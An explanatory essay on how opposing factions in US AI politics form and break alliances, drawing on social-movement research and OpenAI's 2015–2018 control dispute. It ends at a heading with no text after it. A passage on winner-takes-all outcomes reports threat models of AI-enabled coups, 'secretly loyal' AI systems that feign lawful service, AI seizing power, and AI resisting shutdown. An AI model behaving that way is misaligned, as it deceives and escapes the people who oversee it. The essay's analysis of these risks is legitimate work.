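# Coalitions of People Who Disagree in the Debates over Transformative AI

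## The factions, and the ways people can agree without sharing reasons

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change society and the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. People disagree about how soon it will come, whether it will do more good than harm, and who should decide these things, but groups with opposite answers have repeatedly acted together. Between 2015 and 2026 they did so to keep one company from controlling AI, to block a law, to call for a ban, and to slow a race between companies. A disagreement-crossing coalition is a set of groups that act together on one aim while still disagreeing about their reasons or about other aims. Most of the known cases, and most of the names for the groups involved, are American.

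### Six factions

The debate over AI has more than two sides. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, described a range of competing voices and ideologies. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted six camps in American politics, though not every member would choose the label: AI safety, AI ethics, AI populists, MAGA populists, the tech right and the pragmatists.

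People in the AI safety faction worry mainly about catastrophe, or about humans losing control of advanced AI. They want binding rules on the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, and they want both parties to take up the issue. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces the faction to two sources. One is the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1998 wanted to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible and then grew steadily more afraid of it. The other is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $530 million into reducing AI risk since 2016. (It also funds the journalism center where Justen works, as Justen discloses.) After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the faction grew and also began to worry about mass job loss and concentrated power. It is still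 split over Anthropic, a frontier lab that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Yudkowsky's allies think the company is racing to build the thing it warns about, while others consider it the one cautious competitor and think it might get the rest to raise their standards.

The AI ethics faction is mainly concerned with present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. It took shape in the mid-2010s and was energized in large part by research from 2016 on racial bias in facial recognition and prison-sentencing tools. Timnit Gebru, who studied bias at Google until 2020, is its best-known figure. Its members have worked for disclosure and legal protections, and more recently have objected to AI's use of water, energy and copyrighted work. Many of them resent that speculative dangers draw attention away from people whom AI systems already hurt.

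AI populists, mostly on the left, are mainly concerned with who holds power over AI. Gage writes in *AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the same guide, that they start from a view of who has power, while the other camps each start from a view of what AI is. Populists think most people are open to the technology but object to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that currently come with it. They object to harms such as deepfakes and job loss in their own right, and also see them as a way to recruit people to larger demands about wealth. Many back a moratorium on new data centers, although some think it is the wrong fight to attach to AI regulation.

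MAGA populists are supporters of President Trump who distrust the large technology companies and oppose the White House's light regulation of AI. Justen says they worry about job loss, children's safety, and the threat to traditional family and religious values, and identifies the broadcaster Steve Bannon as their leading voice. How much of the MAGA movement they represent is disputed. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported on Humans First, a group led by a longtime Tea Party organizer that campaigns for an "America First AI policy." Its spokesman expects the president to eventually side with his base. Conservative outlets have disavowed the group, critics call it a front aligned with the left, and a source told Axios that no one in it has influence in the White House.

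The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who favor fast AI development and light regulation, among them the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the White House adviser David Sacks. They expect AI to bring abundance, and they believe delay would leave lives unsaved and discoveries unmade. They fear that regulation will entrench the biggest companies, give governments new ways to control citizens, and help China. Their central demand is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

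The pragmatists are harder to identify with a single fear. Gage briefly describes them as shaping the text of bills and staying out of campaigns, which suggests they care most about whether a rule can pass and then work. Justen leaves Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's thesis, that AI is transformative in the way that electricity or the internet was, off the list of tribes because nobody holds conferences, lobbies or spends millions on its behalf, though it might seem a natural theory for the pragmatists.

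The factions people identify depend on the evidence they examine. Gage looks at organizations and money, and identifies six factions, three of which spent heavily on the 2026 elections. *AI discourse analyzed* looks at social media. It used AI to summarize the views of about 740 accounts from some 400,000 posts, and found five clusters. Two of them contain people worried about safety, whom Gage puts in one faction. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) prefers a single axis, populism against institutionalism, but adds that Trump's own AI order doesn't fit it, because the order serves economic elites at the expense of the consumer protections that populists want.

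The camps are also divided internally, and a person can side with one faction on one bill and another on the next. In *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, Leicht lists the American right's instincts on AI as small government, suspicion of technology corporations, keeping jobs at home and staying ahead of foreign rivals, and notes that these sometimes clash. Labor is divided too. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centers bring, while two unions of teachers and professors fund a populist campaign group.

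### Words that change meaning

The factions share a vocabulary, which makes their differences harder to notice. "Safety" is the worst example. In Gage's glossary it means preventing extinction to the AI safety faction, preventing bias and discrimination to AI ethics, and protecting children to MAGA populists. To the tech right it often means disguised regulatory capture, in which large companies use rules to shut out small ones. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* quotes, lists "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the ideas it condemns. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", something everyone supports and each side defines for itself.

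People use "accountability" in two main senses. AI safety people tend to mean evaluations, in which testers probe a model for dangerous abilities. AI populists mean antitrust cases and subpoenas, so a company could pass every evaluation and still be unaccountable in their view. "Democratize AI" divides people more sharply. Andreessen's firm uses it to mean open-source models and fewer rules, so that anyone can build AI. AI populists and the nonprofit Mozilla use it to mean public ownership and public access.

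Gage based this glossary on observation, not a survey, and many individuals will not fit it. Still, other observers report the same pattern with other phrases. Justen finds that AI safety advocates use "beat China" to argue for withholding advanced chips from China, while the tech right uses it to argue for selling them.

### Who might win

A winner-takes-all outcome is a future in which one company, state, small group or AI system gains lasting control through advanced AI. Members of several factions fear this outcome, but they imagine different winners.

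Populists of both kinds mostly have a company in mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a temporary lead could become permanent. A company at the frontier could file patents on an unprecedented scale, use its temporary influence to shape regulation, and take control of untapped sources of power. Explosive growth could then leave a smaller share of people or companies with a larger share of wealth.

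A state could use the same kind of lead against other countries. It could also use AI against its own people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that a government depends on soldiers and police, so it cannot go too far in antagonizing them or the population they come from. They can also refuse orders. Both restraints weaken if machines do most of their work. Protest also loses force once a state can predict unrest and shut it down early. Tech-right writers have this outcome in mind when they warn about government control of AI.

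The third possible winner is a small group. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their systems before release, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and, with no effective oversight, begin to use it to consolidate power. An AI-enabled coup needs very few people, unlike a traditional coup, which needs many human conspirators, any of whom may refuse to take part or reveal the plot. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on another route, "secretly loyal" systems that, like a human spy, seem to serve the law while working for one actor. Because a whole AI workforce might derive from a handful of models, someone could corrupt all of it by corrupting those few models.

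Last, the winner could be an AI system. *The three main doctrines* uses the label "extinction doctrine" for the views of people who think superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, is possible and may well arrive soon. They argue, among other things, that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist being turned off. The fear of an AI seizing power may be closer than it looks to the fear of a person doing so. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person who attempts such a coup must trust AI to carry it out and can't easily use humans to check it at the same time, which creates an opportunity for an AI seeking power for itself. If that is right, people who fear a tyrant and people who fear a rogue machine have reason to support some of the same precautions.

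They may quickly disagree about remedies. One way to prevent capture by a single actor is to spread AI widely, with open models, many competing firms and no central gatekeeper. But this adds competitors, and each has reason to cut corners on testing and hand decisions to AI because its rivals are doing so. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could then lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without anyone seizing control. The opposite remedy is central control, such as a licensing regime that confines the strongest models to a few supervised labs. That makes it possible to slow down and enforce rules, but it also gives people a reason to try to capture the regulator or the labs, since whoever succeeds would control nearly everything.

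So two people who both dread a winner-takes-all outcome can disagree about the same licensing bill, because one thinks it would slow a potential winner and the other thinks it would entrench one. Some measures avoid this trade-off, at least in part. Rules about who inside a company may use an unreleased model, and who monitors them, neither spread the technology nor concentrate it further. Factions should find it easier to agree on such rules, though this is a guess based on the structure of the problem.

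### Four kinds of agreement

People who disagree this much can still end up on the same side in at least four ways, each with its own weak point.

When people want the same result for different reasons, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an incompletely theorized agreement. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gave the example of a law protecting endangered species. One person supports it because they think humans owe something to nature itself, another because they want stable ecosystems, and a third because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, wrote that people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular and offer no more theory than the decision needs. In AI politics, progressive and libertarian members of Congress can both vote to stop data brokers from supplying data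 for government surveillance, even if they disagree about what government is for. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed the idea as a basis for cooperation between researchers who worry about near-term harms and those who worry about long-term ones.

Sunstein was mostly describing judges, whose agreements hold partly because they have to decide the case in front of them and then keep working together. Campaigners have no such duty and can leave. Their agreement is also at risk whenever a new question comes up that the particular result doesn't settle, because someone then has to appeal to a principle the others may not share.

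A second possibility is that people want the same means for opposed ends. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. His example is laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for them because they want less drinking, and bootleggers support them because the closures send customers their way. Regulators go along because the law is easy to administer. The friends of endangered species differ only in their reasons, but these partners also have conflicting goals, since the bootleggers would be out of business if the Baptists got what they really want.

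The tech right's charge of regulatory capture has this form, with sincere people making the moral case for AI rules and the largest labs lobbying for rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The charge may be true of some companies and some rules. But bootleggers and Baptists behave alike in public, so a company's support for a law is no evidence of which it is. Telling them apart requires details, such as whether the company still backs the rule when an amendment removes its commercial advantage. Yandle later called the idea a "perhaps novel but crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, though by then other scholars had applied it to everything from antitrust to the North American trade agreement.

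Groups can also unite against a proposal without agreeing on what should replace it. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 drew opposition from left-wing senators such as Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, as well as from union leaders, religious conservatives, Bannon, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman. They had no common plan for regulating AI and did not need one to block the moratorium. This makes a blocking coalition much easier to assemble than one that must write a law, but it also leaves the members with little to hold them together once the proposal is defeated.

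Finally, people may value the same word but mean different things by it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls such a group a conflationary alliance. He arrived at the idea after asking about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". They gave well over a dozen different answers, and most were surprised to learn what others had said, even though nearly all had agreed that consciousness is valuable. The interviews were informal and Critch reported them from memory, so they are evidence that such confusion occurs but weak evidence of how often. The reasoning behind the idea doesn't depend on them. The more meanings a word covers, the more people can rally to it, and a precise definition would split them into smaller groups, so members have reason to leave the word vague. A petition for "AI safety" could collect signatures from someone who fears extinction and someone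 who fears that a chatbot will harm a child.

Sunstein described a similar case, in which legislators often agree to require that regulation be "reasonable" or provide "a margin of safety" and leave an agency to decide what that means. The legislators usually know that they disagree about the details and have chosen to postpone the fight. Members of a conflationary alliance may not know that they disagree, and they can feel betrayed when they find out, typically when someone has to draft the actual text. "Winner-takes-all" could become a term of this sort, because people who fear that outcome have many different winners in mind.

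### A worked example: joining, and leaving

Each member has to find a coalition worth staying in, whatever kind of agreement it rests on. Some invented numbers illustrate how small the advantage of staying can be.

Suppose three partners want to defeat the same bill, and a win is worth 100 to each. A partner who campaigns alone has a 0.2 chance of success, so campaigning alone is worth 20. If all three campaign together, the chance rises to 0.5, which is worth 50. But being seen with the others angers supporters or worries donors, which lowers the value to each partner by 10. Joining is still worth 40, so all three join.

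Now suppose the bill's sponsors offer one partner a side deal, a concession to one member of a coalition that wins it away from the others. The concession is certain and worth 45 to that partner. The partner accepts because 45 is more than the value of an even chance of 100, less the embarrassment.

| Choice for one partner | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign alone | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
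| Join, with all three in | 0.5 × 100 − 10 | 40 |
| Take the side deal | certain | 45 |
| Stay, after one partner has left | 0.35 × 100 − 10 | 25 |

The departure cuts the chance of winning to 0.35. The two who remain now get 25 from staying and would get 20 from going alone, so their gain from the alliance has dropped from 20 to 5. A further loss of more than 5, such as from one embarrassing headline about the other partner, would end the alliance. Nobody has changed their mind about the bill. The sponsors had to satisfy only one of the three opponents, and they gave that one less than half of what a win would have been worth.

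The sums assume that a partner who leaves gives up the prize. In politics that is often false, because a bill's defeat benefits everyone who opposed it, including those who left the coalition. A partner who quits and watches the other two fight still has a 0.35 chance of getting the 100, without any embarrassment. Quitting is then worth 35 and staying is worth 40, so a concession worth slightly more than 5 is enough to persuade the partner to leave.

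## What research on earlier alliances between opponents found

Sociologists who study protest movements have found that whether a partner stays in an alliance depends on trust, reputation and party loyalty as well as the odds of winning. Most of their evidence comes from partners who already partly agreed, such as labor unions and environmental groups. Alliances between real opponents are rarer, and researchers don't agree on whether they count as coalitions.

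### How much partners need to agree

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews research on alliances in movements ranging from disarmament to gay rights. It lists five things that help a coalition form: personal ties between groups, organizations with broad aims and a clear division of labor, compatible ideologies and identities, a political threat or opportunity, and enough resources. The same things help a coalition survive, along with the trust and commitment that partners develop by working together.

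Holly McCammon and Nella Van Dyke compared a wide range of coalition case studies in 2010. According to Whittier's summary in *Rethinking Coalitions* (2014), they found that every coalition had either compatible ideologies or a shared threat behind it, and most had compatible ideologies. Opponents lack compatible ideologies by definition, and even a shared threat did not unite groups whose ideologies were far apart.

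The sociologist Jeffrey Haydu drew a more hopeful conclusion from the American campaign for clean food in the late 19th century, which Van Dyke and Amos discuss. Farmers joined because they feared big business in the East. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union thought impure food gave people diseased appetites and led them to drink. The National Consumers' League thought women had a duty to protect their households. Haydu argued that these different interpretations broadened the coalition. The coalition looks like an example of an incompletely theorized agreement, because its members supported the same campaign for different reasons.

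The two findings may be compatible. Haydu's groups had different reasons, but none saw the others' wider aims as a threat. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that the amount of agreement needed also depends on how closely partners work together. Partners in a loose alliance can differ a lot, while those who attend the same meetings and plan the same events need more in common. If so, opponents should find it much easier to sign a joint letter than to run a joint organization.

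### Threat, and the trouble with winning

*Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (Staggenborg, 1986) is a case study of American groups that defended abortion rights. According to Van Dyke and Amos, the groups worked together when they faced a threat, such as a proposed cut to public funding of abortions for poor women, and also when they saw an opportunity. Part of Staggenborg's explanation is that supporters give more when a victory or a loss seems close, so organizations compete less for donations and can cooperate more easily. By the same logic, when a threat eases, donations should fall and the groups should become rivals again.

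Halfmann (2023), in *Mechanisms of Coalition Formation*, gives another reason why an opening can produce a coalition. Before the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, the National Association for Repeal of Abortion Laws sometimes moved its campaign to a new political venue. It lacked the resources it needed there, so it looked for another organization that had them.

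The later history of the conflict suggests that winning can weaken a movement. Staggenborg (2024), in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, writes that *Roe* energized the losers and made it harder for the winners to mobilize. In 1992 the Supreme Court kept *Roe* but allowed restrictions such as a 24-hour waiting period, and both sides quickly declared that they had lost. Staggenborg thinks they understood that a threat helps mobilize supporters. When the Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, abortion's opponents lost the goal that had united them for almost fifty years. Some wanted state bans, others wanted to stop women from traveling to other states, and the movement's liberals wanted a broader social safety net.

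But some movements continue after they win. The abortion rights movement continued after its 1973 victory because its opponents kept attacking, which suggests that partners split after a win mainly when the losing side gives up or when they have nothing else in common.

A victory can also change which disagreements matter. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, had worked with the National Organization for Women on equal rights and domestic violence. Feminist organizations rarely discussed abortion in the early 1970s, so the disagreement was tolerable. After *Roe*, abortion became a defining issue, and Feminists for Life had more and more trouble finding partners, although its position had not changed.

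### Promises, rules and go-betweens

In *Coalitions of Contention*, Levi and Murphy (2006) studied the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization, which sets rules for international trade. They compared successful and failed attempts to build coalitions, which is an unusual strength of their design. They focused on event coalitions, which form around one protest, rather than alliances that last through a longer campaign.

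They found that common interests and a shared way of describing the problem were necessary but not enough. Each organization's representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and they had to make believable promises to deliver what they had offered and to resolve the conflicts that were bound to come up. Agreed rules for settling disputes make the second promise easier to believe, because partners don't have to rely on each other's goodwill. Partners in a single march may get by with few rules, but a longer alliance needs more because it will have more disputes and more occasions for someone to break a promise.

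Van Dyke and Amos describe an alliance of unions and community groups that lasted partly because the community groups left it to the unions to represent workers. They also describe an interfaith coalition that held sessions in which ordinary supporters questioned its representatives.

People with ties to several organizations, whom researchers call brokers, can also help coalitions form. The connections of five activists, together with earlier collaborations, explained which groups joined Win Without War, a coalition against the US invasion of Iraq. A survey of environmental leaders, *Coalition work among environmental groups*, found that groups led by professionals with ties to other organizations were more likely to join coalitions. In Berlin, by contrast, feminist organizations never joined a strike by day care workers, and Van Dyke and Amos point out that the strikers had nobody inside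 those organizations to make their case. Brokers can also limit the damage when an alliance ends. Heaney and Rojas (2008), in *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*, found that a split weakened ties between the former partners but gave groups outside the quarrel a chance to connect them.

Sharing resources has risks. An alliance of unions and environmentalists in Wisconsin lasted ten years with staff and communications that the unions provided, and the unions' decline contributed to the alliance's collapse. A poor partner may also have to change its message to suit a rich one. The Ogoni people of Nigeria played down their main demand, for indigenous rights and autonomy, and emphasized pollution and economic exploitation to win the support of groups such as Greenpeace.

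### Working with an enemy

In the 1980s, American feminists and religious conservatives both tried to get rid of pornography, and scholars have often cited this as the only coalition between ideological opponents. The feminists thought pornography degraded women and encouraged violence against them, while the conservatives objected to its depiction of sex outside marriage and thought it endangered families. Whittier examined archives, congressional hearings and court briefs, and concluded that the two groups had not formed a coalition.

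Feminists and conservatives came closest to each other in city politics. In 1983 the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted an ordinance that would let women sue the makers and distributors of pornography for violating their civil rights. Conservatives hoped it would get around the free-speech limits on obscenity law. Feminist groups campaigned for it in Minneapolis with almost no conservative involvement. A few months later conservatives campaigned for it in Indianapolis, where MacKinnon was the only feminist involved and worked mostly behind the scenes. Its sponsor there, Beulah Coughenour, an antifeminist Republican on the city council, told a journalist that collaborating with radical feminists was "very dangerous." MacKinnon repeatedly had to defend the collaboration to other feminists. The mayor of Minneapolis vetoed the ordinance, and the courts struck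 down the Indianapolis version.

Antipornography feminists and religious conservatives barely cooperated in national politics. Congress held 27 hearings on pornography between 1981 and 1991, and 13 witnesses from each movement testified, but only one hearing had witnesses from both. Twelve of the 13 conservatives were affiliated with organizations, compared with four of the feminists. Outside groups and individuals filed 40 briefs in eight Supreme Court cases. Religious conservative organizations filed 11 of them and antipornography feminists filed none, since the cases mostly concerned obscenity and zoning laws that the feminists opposed. For a few years conservatives borrowed the feminists' language about harm to women. They abandoned the civil rights approach after the final ruling against the ordinance in 1986 and had mostly dropped the borrowed language by 1988.

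Whittier calls such groups collaborative adversarial movements, which share a goal but oppose each other's wider agenda. These relationships are unstable because each side risks its reputation among its own supporters, and the results tend to favor the side with more powerful allies. In this case that side was the conservatives, who had allies in the Reagan administration. The feminists were also weaker because they were fighting among themselves over the issue, which kept the major women's organizations away from it.

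The term "disagreement-crossing coalition" is looser than Whittier's idea of a coalition. It would cover Indianapolis but hardly the hearings in Washington, where two movements happened to lobby the same people. Two groups that back the same AI bill may resemble either case, and their public statements won't always show which.

### When one party wins

The most extensive data on why partners leave come from the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Heaney and Rojas (2011), in *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, drew on 5,398 surveys of demonstrators. The surveys covered 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, and the researchers also interviewed 40 movement leaders, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011). Democrats' share of participants fell from 37 percent in January 2009, when Barack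 Obama became president, to 19 percent that November. The share who belonged to third parties rose from 16 to 34 percent. Obama kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan, so Democrats were leaving the movement after their party had won the presidency but while the wars continued.

The pattern also appears over a longer period. For *Party in the Street* (Heaney and Rojas, 2015), research teams surveyed more than 10,000 people at protests from 2004 to 2010. *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*, Reason's review of the book, reports that Democrats made up 36 to 54 percent of protesters at the movement's peak and around 20 percent after 2009. The budget of United for Peace and Justice, the leading antiwar coalition, fell from more than $1 million to less than $100,000 by 2010.

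Heaney and Rojas argue that people usually identify more strongly, and for longer, with a party than with a movement. They say many Democrats still disliked the wars but trusted Obama to handle them, and turned their attention to health care. Reason magazine's reviewer considers this explanation too kind to those Democrats, since they did not return to the antiwar movement once the health care law had passed.

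The drop in the Democrats' share can't fully explain why the protests shrank, though. If a crowd of 100 included 54 Democrats, and enough of them left to reduce their share to 20 percent while everyone else stayed, about 58 people would remain. The largest rallies shrank from hundreds of thousands of people to hundreds between 2007 and 2009, so most of the other protesters must have stopped coming too. In the chapter *Social Movements in a Polarized America*, Heaney and Rojas accept that burnout and a shortage of money after the financial crisis played a part. The Democrats' exit may also have driven others away by breaking up the broadest coalition, but surveys of people at protests can't show why anyone stayed home.

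Keeping political parties at a distance can also weaken a movement. Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality, rejected offers of solidarity from a progressive campaign group. Heaney and Rojas think this aversion to parties drastically narrowed its support.

### What to expect of the AI alliances

These studies share a weakness because researchers usually start with a coalition they can see. A threat that failed to unite anyone leaves little to study, so threats probably look better at uniting opponents than they are. The failed attempts in Levi and Murphy's work and the Berlin strike are exceptions.

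Few studies test causes directly. Trust may keep partners together, but partners who stay together for other reasons also come to trust each other. The explanations are also flexible enough to fit almost any case. Threats and opportunities both help coalitions form. So do scarce resources, which give groups a reason to pool what they have, and plentiful ones, which give them enough to share. Van Dyke and Amos add that researchers have done surprisingly little work on right-wing coalitions. This is a serious gap for AI politics, because conservatives belong to many of the alliances.

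The research still supports some expectations, provided they are specific enough to be proved wrong. The expectation about side deals has the weakest basis, because Van Dyke and Amos's review doesn't cover them. It rests on the kind of reasoning used in the earlier example of three partners.

| Expectation | Main basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A specific, near threat brings opponents together | Staggenborg | Opponents unite when nothing is pressing, or a serious threat unites nobody |
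| Brokers help an alliance last | Van Dyke and Amos | Partners with no go-between stay together for years |
| Explicit rules help an alliance last | Levi and Murphy | Alliances with clear rules break up as quickly as those without |
| Members choose their party when it conflicts with the alliance | Heaney and Rojas | Members keep opposing their own party's leaders after those leaders take a side |
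| Side deals draw members away | Reasoning about incentives | Members refuse generous concessions and stay |
| Reputational cost keeps cooperation limited, hidden or short | Whittier | Opponents cooperate openly and keep their supporters |
| A partial victory divides the winners | Staggenborg | The partners win something and then take up another joint aim |

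## OpenAI: an alliance against one company controlling AI, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose founders did not want Google to control advanced AI alone. The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab led by Demis Hassabis. Four of OpenAI's eleven founders dominated the later disputes: Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator; Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX; Greg Brockman, a software executive; and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google. Within two years they were arguing over who should be in charge.

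### What the founders wanted

Many of the founders' emails became public after Musk sued the company, and *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, puts them in order. The two sides in the lawsuit chose much of what was released, so the emails are better evidence of what the founders wrote than of everything they agreed to.

Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world while paying its researchers like startup employees. In June he added that the aim should be "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had AI seemed safest. But he also proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz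 of Facebook. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk answered, "Agree on all."

Musk wanted a counterweight to Google, and had personal reasons as well. He has said that Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously, and he told an interviewer, as Fortune (2023) reported, that recruiting Sutskever from Google ended their friendship. In February 2016 he complained that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but this was an opponent's description, and Hassabis had made an ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. In April 2016 Musk said he had created OpenAI to keep AI's power from being "controlled by any one company or person".

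Brockman hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation toward humanity winning. Sutskever gave up a large income at Google to join, and his emails are mostly about what it would take to build the technology.

The founders meant different things by "open". In his draft of the public announcement, Musk promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible". In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk to warn that publishing everything could help a reckless developer. Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should share the benefits, which did not require sharing the science. Musk replied, "Yup." In 2023 he complained publicly that OpenAI had been created as open source but no longer was. The word had helped them recruit, as a vague word does in a conflationary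 alliance, but Musk must have known about the narrower meaning.

Musk also insisted that they announce a $1 billion funding commitment and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI figures reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). But Musk gave most of the early money. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said in November 2017 that he had provided 70 percent of the cash so far.

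### The dispute over control, 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money. Their goal was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 specialized chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and estimated that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. Brockman reported in July that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be, a view Brockman and Sutskever shared.

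On August 11 OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote that it was time for the next step and called the win "the triggering event." The quarrel followed a success, as one would expect from Staggenborg's work. As OpenAI became more likely to build AGI, it mattered more who would control it.

Shivon Zilis relayed much of the negotiation between Musk and the others. On August 28 she sent him seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever wanted answered. She thought they could accept Musk having near-full control for a while if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. They would not accept any one person having absolute control of AGI, and they wanted an "ironclad" agreement to distribute power after two or three years. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

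The talks continued anyway. According to messages between Zilis and Brockman in early September, Musk wanted a stake of 50 to 60 percent. On September 13 he proposed appointing four directors to the board himself and giving the other three founders three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people, when his four seats would carry a quarter of the votes.

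Musk's proposal had a weakness that the emails don't discuss. He would have appointed four of the first seven directors, and a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore keep the board from growing, so if the founders fell out, Musk's appointees could have kept their four-to-three majority indefinitely. Musk did not expect this to matter because, in his experience, one vote almost never decides a dispute among sensible directors.

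On September 15, Musk had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI (2024), the others came close to accepting his terms. But on September 20, Sutskever sent an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed, telling Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that Musk had said he did not want this, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. He had insisted on being chief executive, although he said he hated the job. They reminded him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk feared Hassabis might create, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to".

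They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control, and that they had been afraid of losing their partners.

Musk answered nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said they could either leave and do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

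OpenAI's founders chose to stop one company from controlling AI by building the technology first. If they succeeded, they would hold the power they feared, so they couldn't simply disband, as a group formed only to block a law can after the vote. They had to decide which of them would exercise that power, and their shared fear gave them no way to settle that. A single leader can raise money and act quickly, but may gain the control the founders joined together to prevent. Shared control is safer only while the partners can work together. A leader can also promise to give up power later, but the others need a way to enforce that promise once the company is valuable.

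The dispute was also about money. Fortune (2026) quotes a note Brockman wrote that September, in which he called this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked what would take him to $1 billion. He thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin both their ability to choose and "the economics". According to OpenAI, Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. In "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever said the hope of money had kept them quiet about control, which suggests the fear of dictatorship was not simply a cover for greed. But Brockman stood to gain from rejecting the terms, and his notes don't show how much that influenced him.

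### Musk's exit and the 2018 charter

Musk next asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he wanted two more board seats, a promise that they would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit each other's staff. They never accepted. They worried that he could leave them in a nonprofit that could not raise enough money while he built a competitor.

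In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, had suggested funding OpenAI by attaching it to Tesla "as its cash cow", and Musk relayed the suggestion as the only path with any hope. Most of the team did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board in February. He said OpenAI could not raise the billions it needed, while the others say he left because they would not give him control. The two explanations are compatible, because Musk thought the money would come through a company he ran.

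Zilis later joined OpenAI's board and helped keep relations with Musk civil until he prepared to launch his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Her mediation seems to have softened the split without preventing it.

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter in which it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI wanted to avoid a late-stage race that left no time for safety precautions. Musk had replied "Sounds fine" to a draft that Altman sent him.

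The promise was an attempt to solve the problem that had divided the founders, because a group willing to let someone else finish first has less need to decide which of its members will win. Brockman had told Musk in January that it doesn't matter who wins "if everyone dies". But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough to finishing and shared its values. Its most likely rivals included people who had left because they no longer trusted its leaders, and those leaders were unlikely to think well of them.

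### Three more breaks

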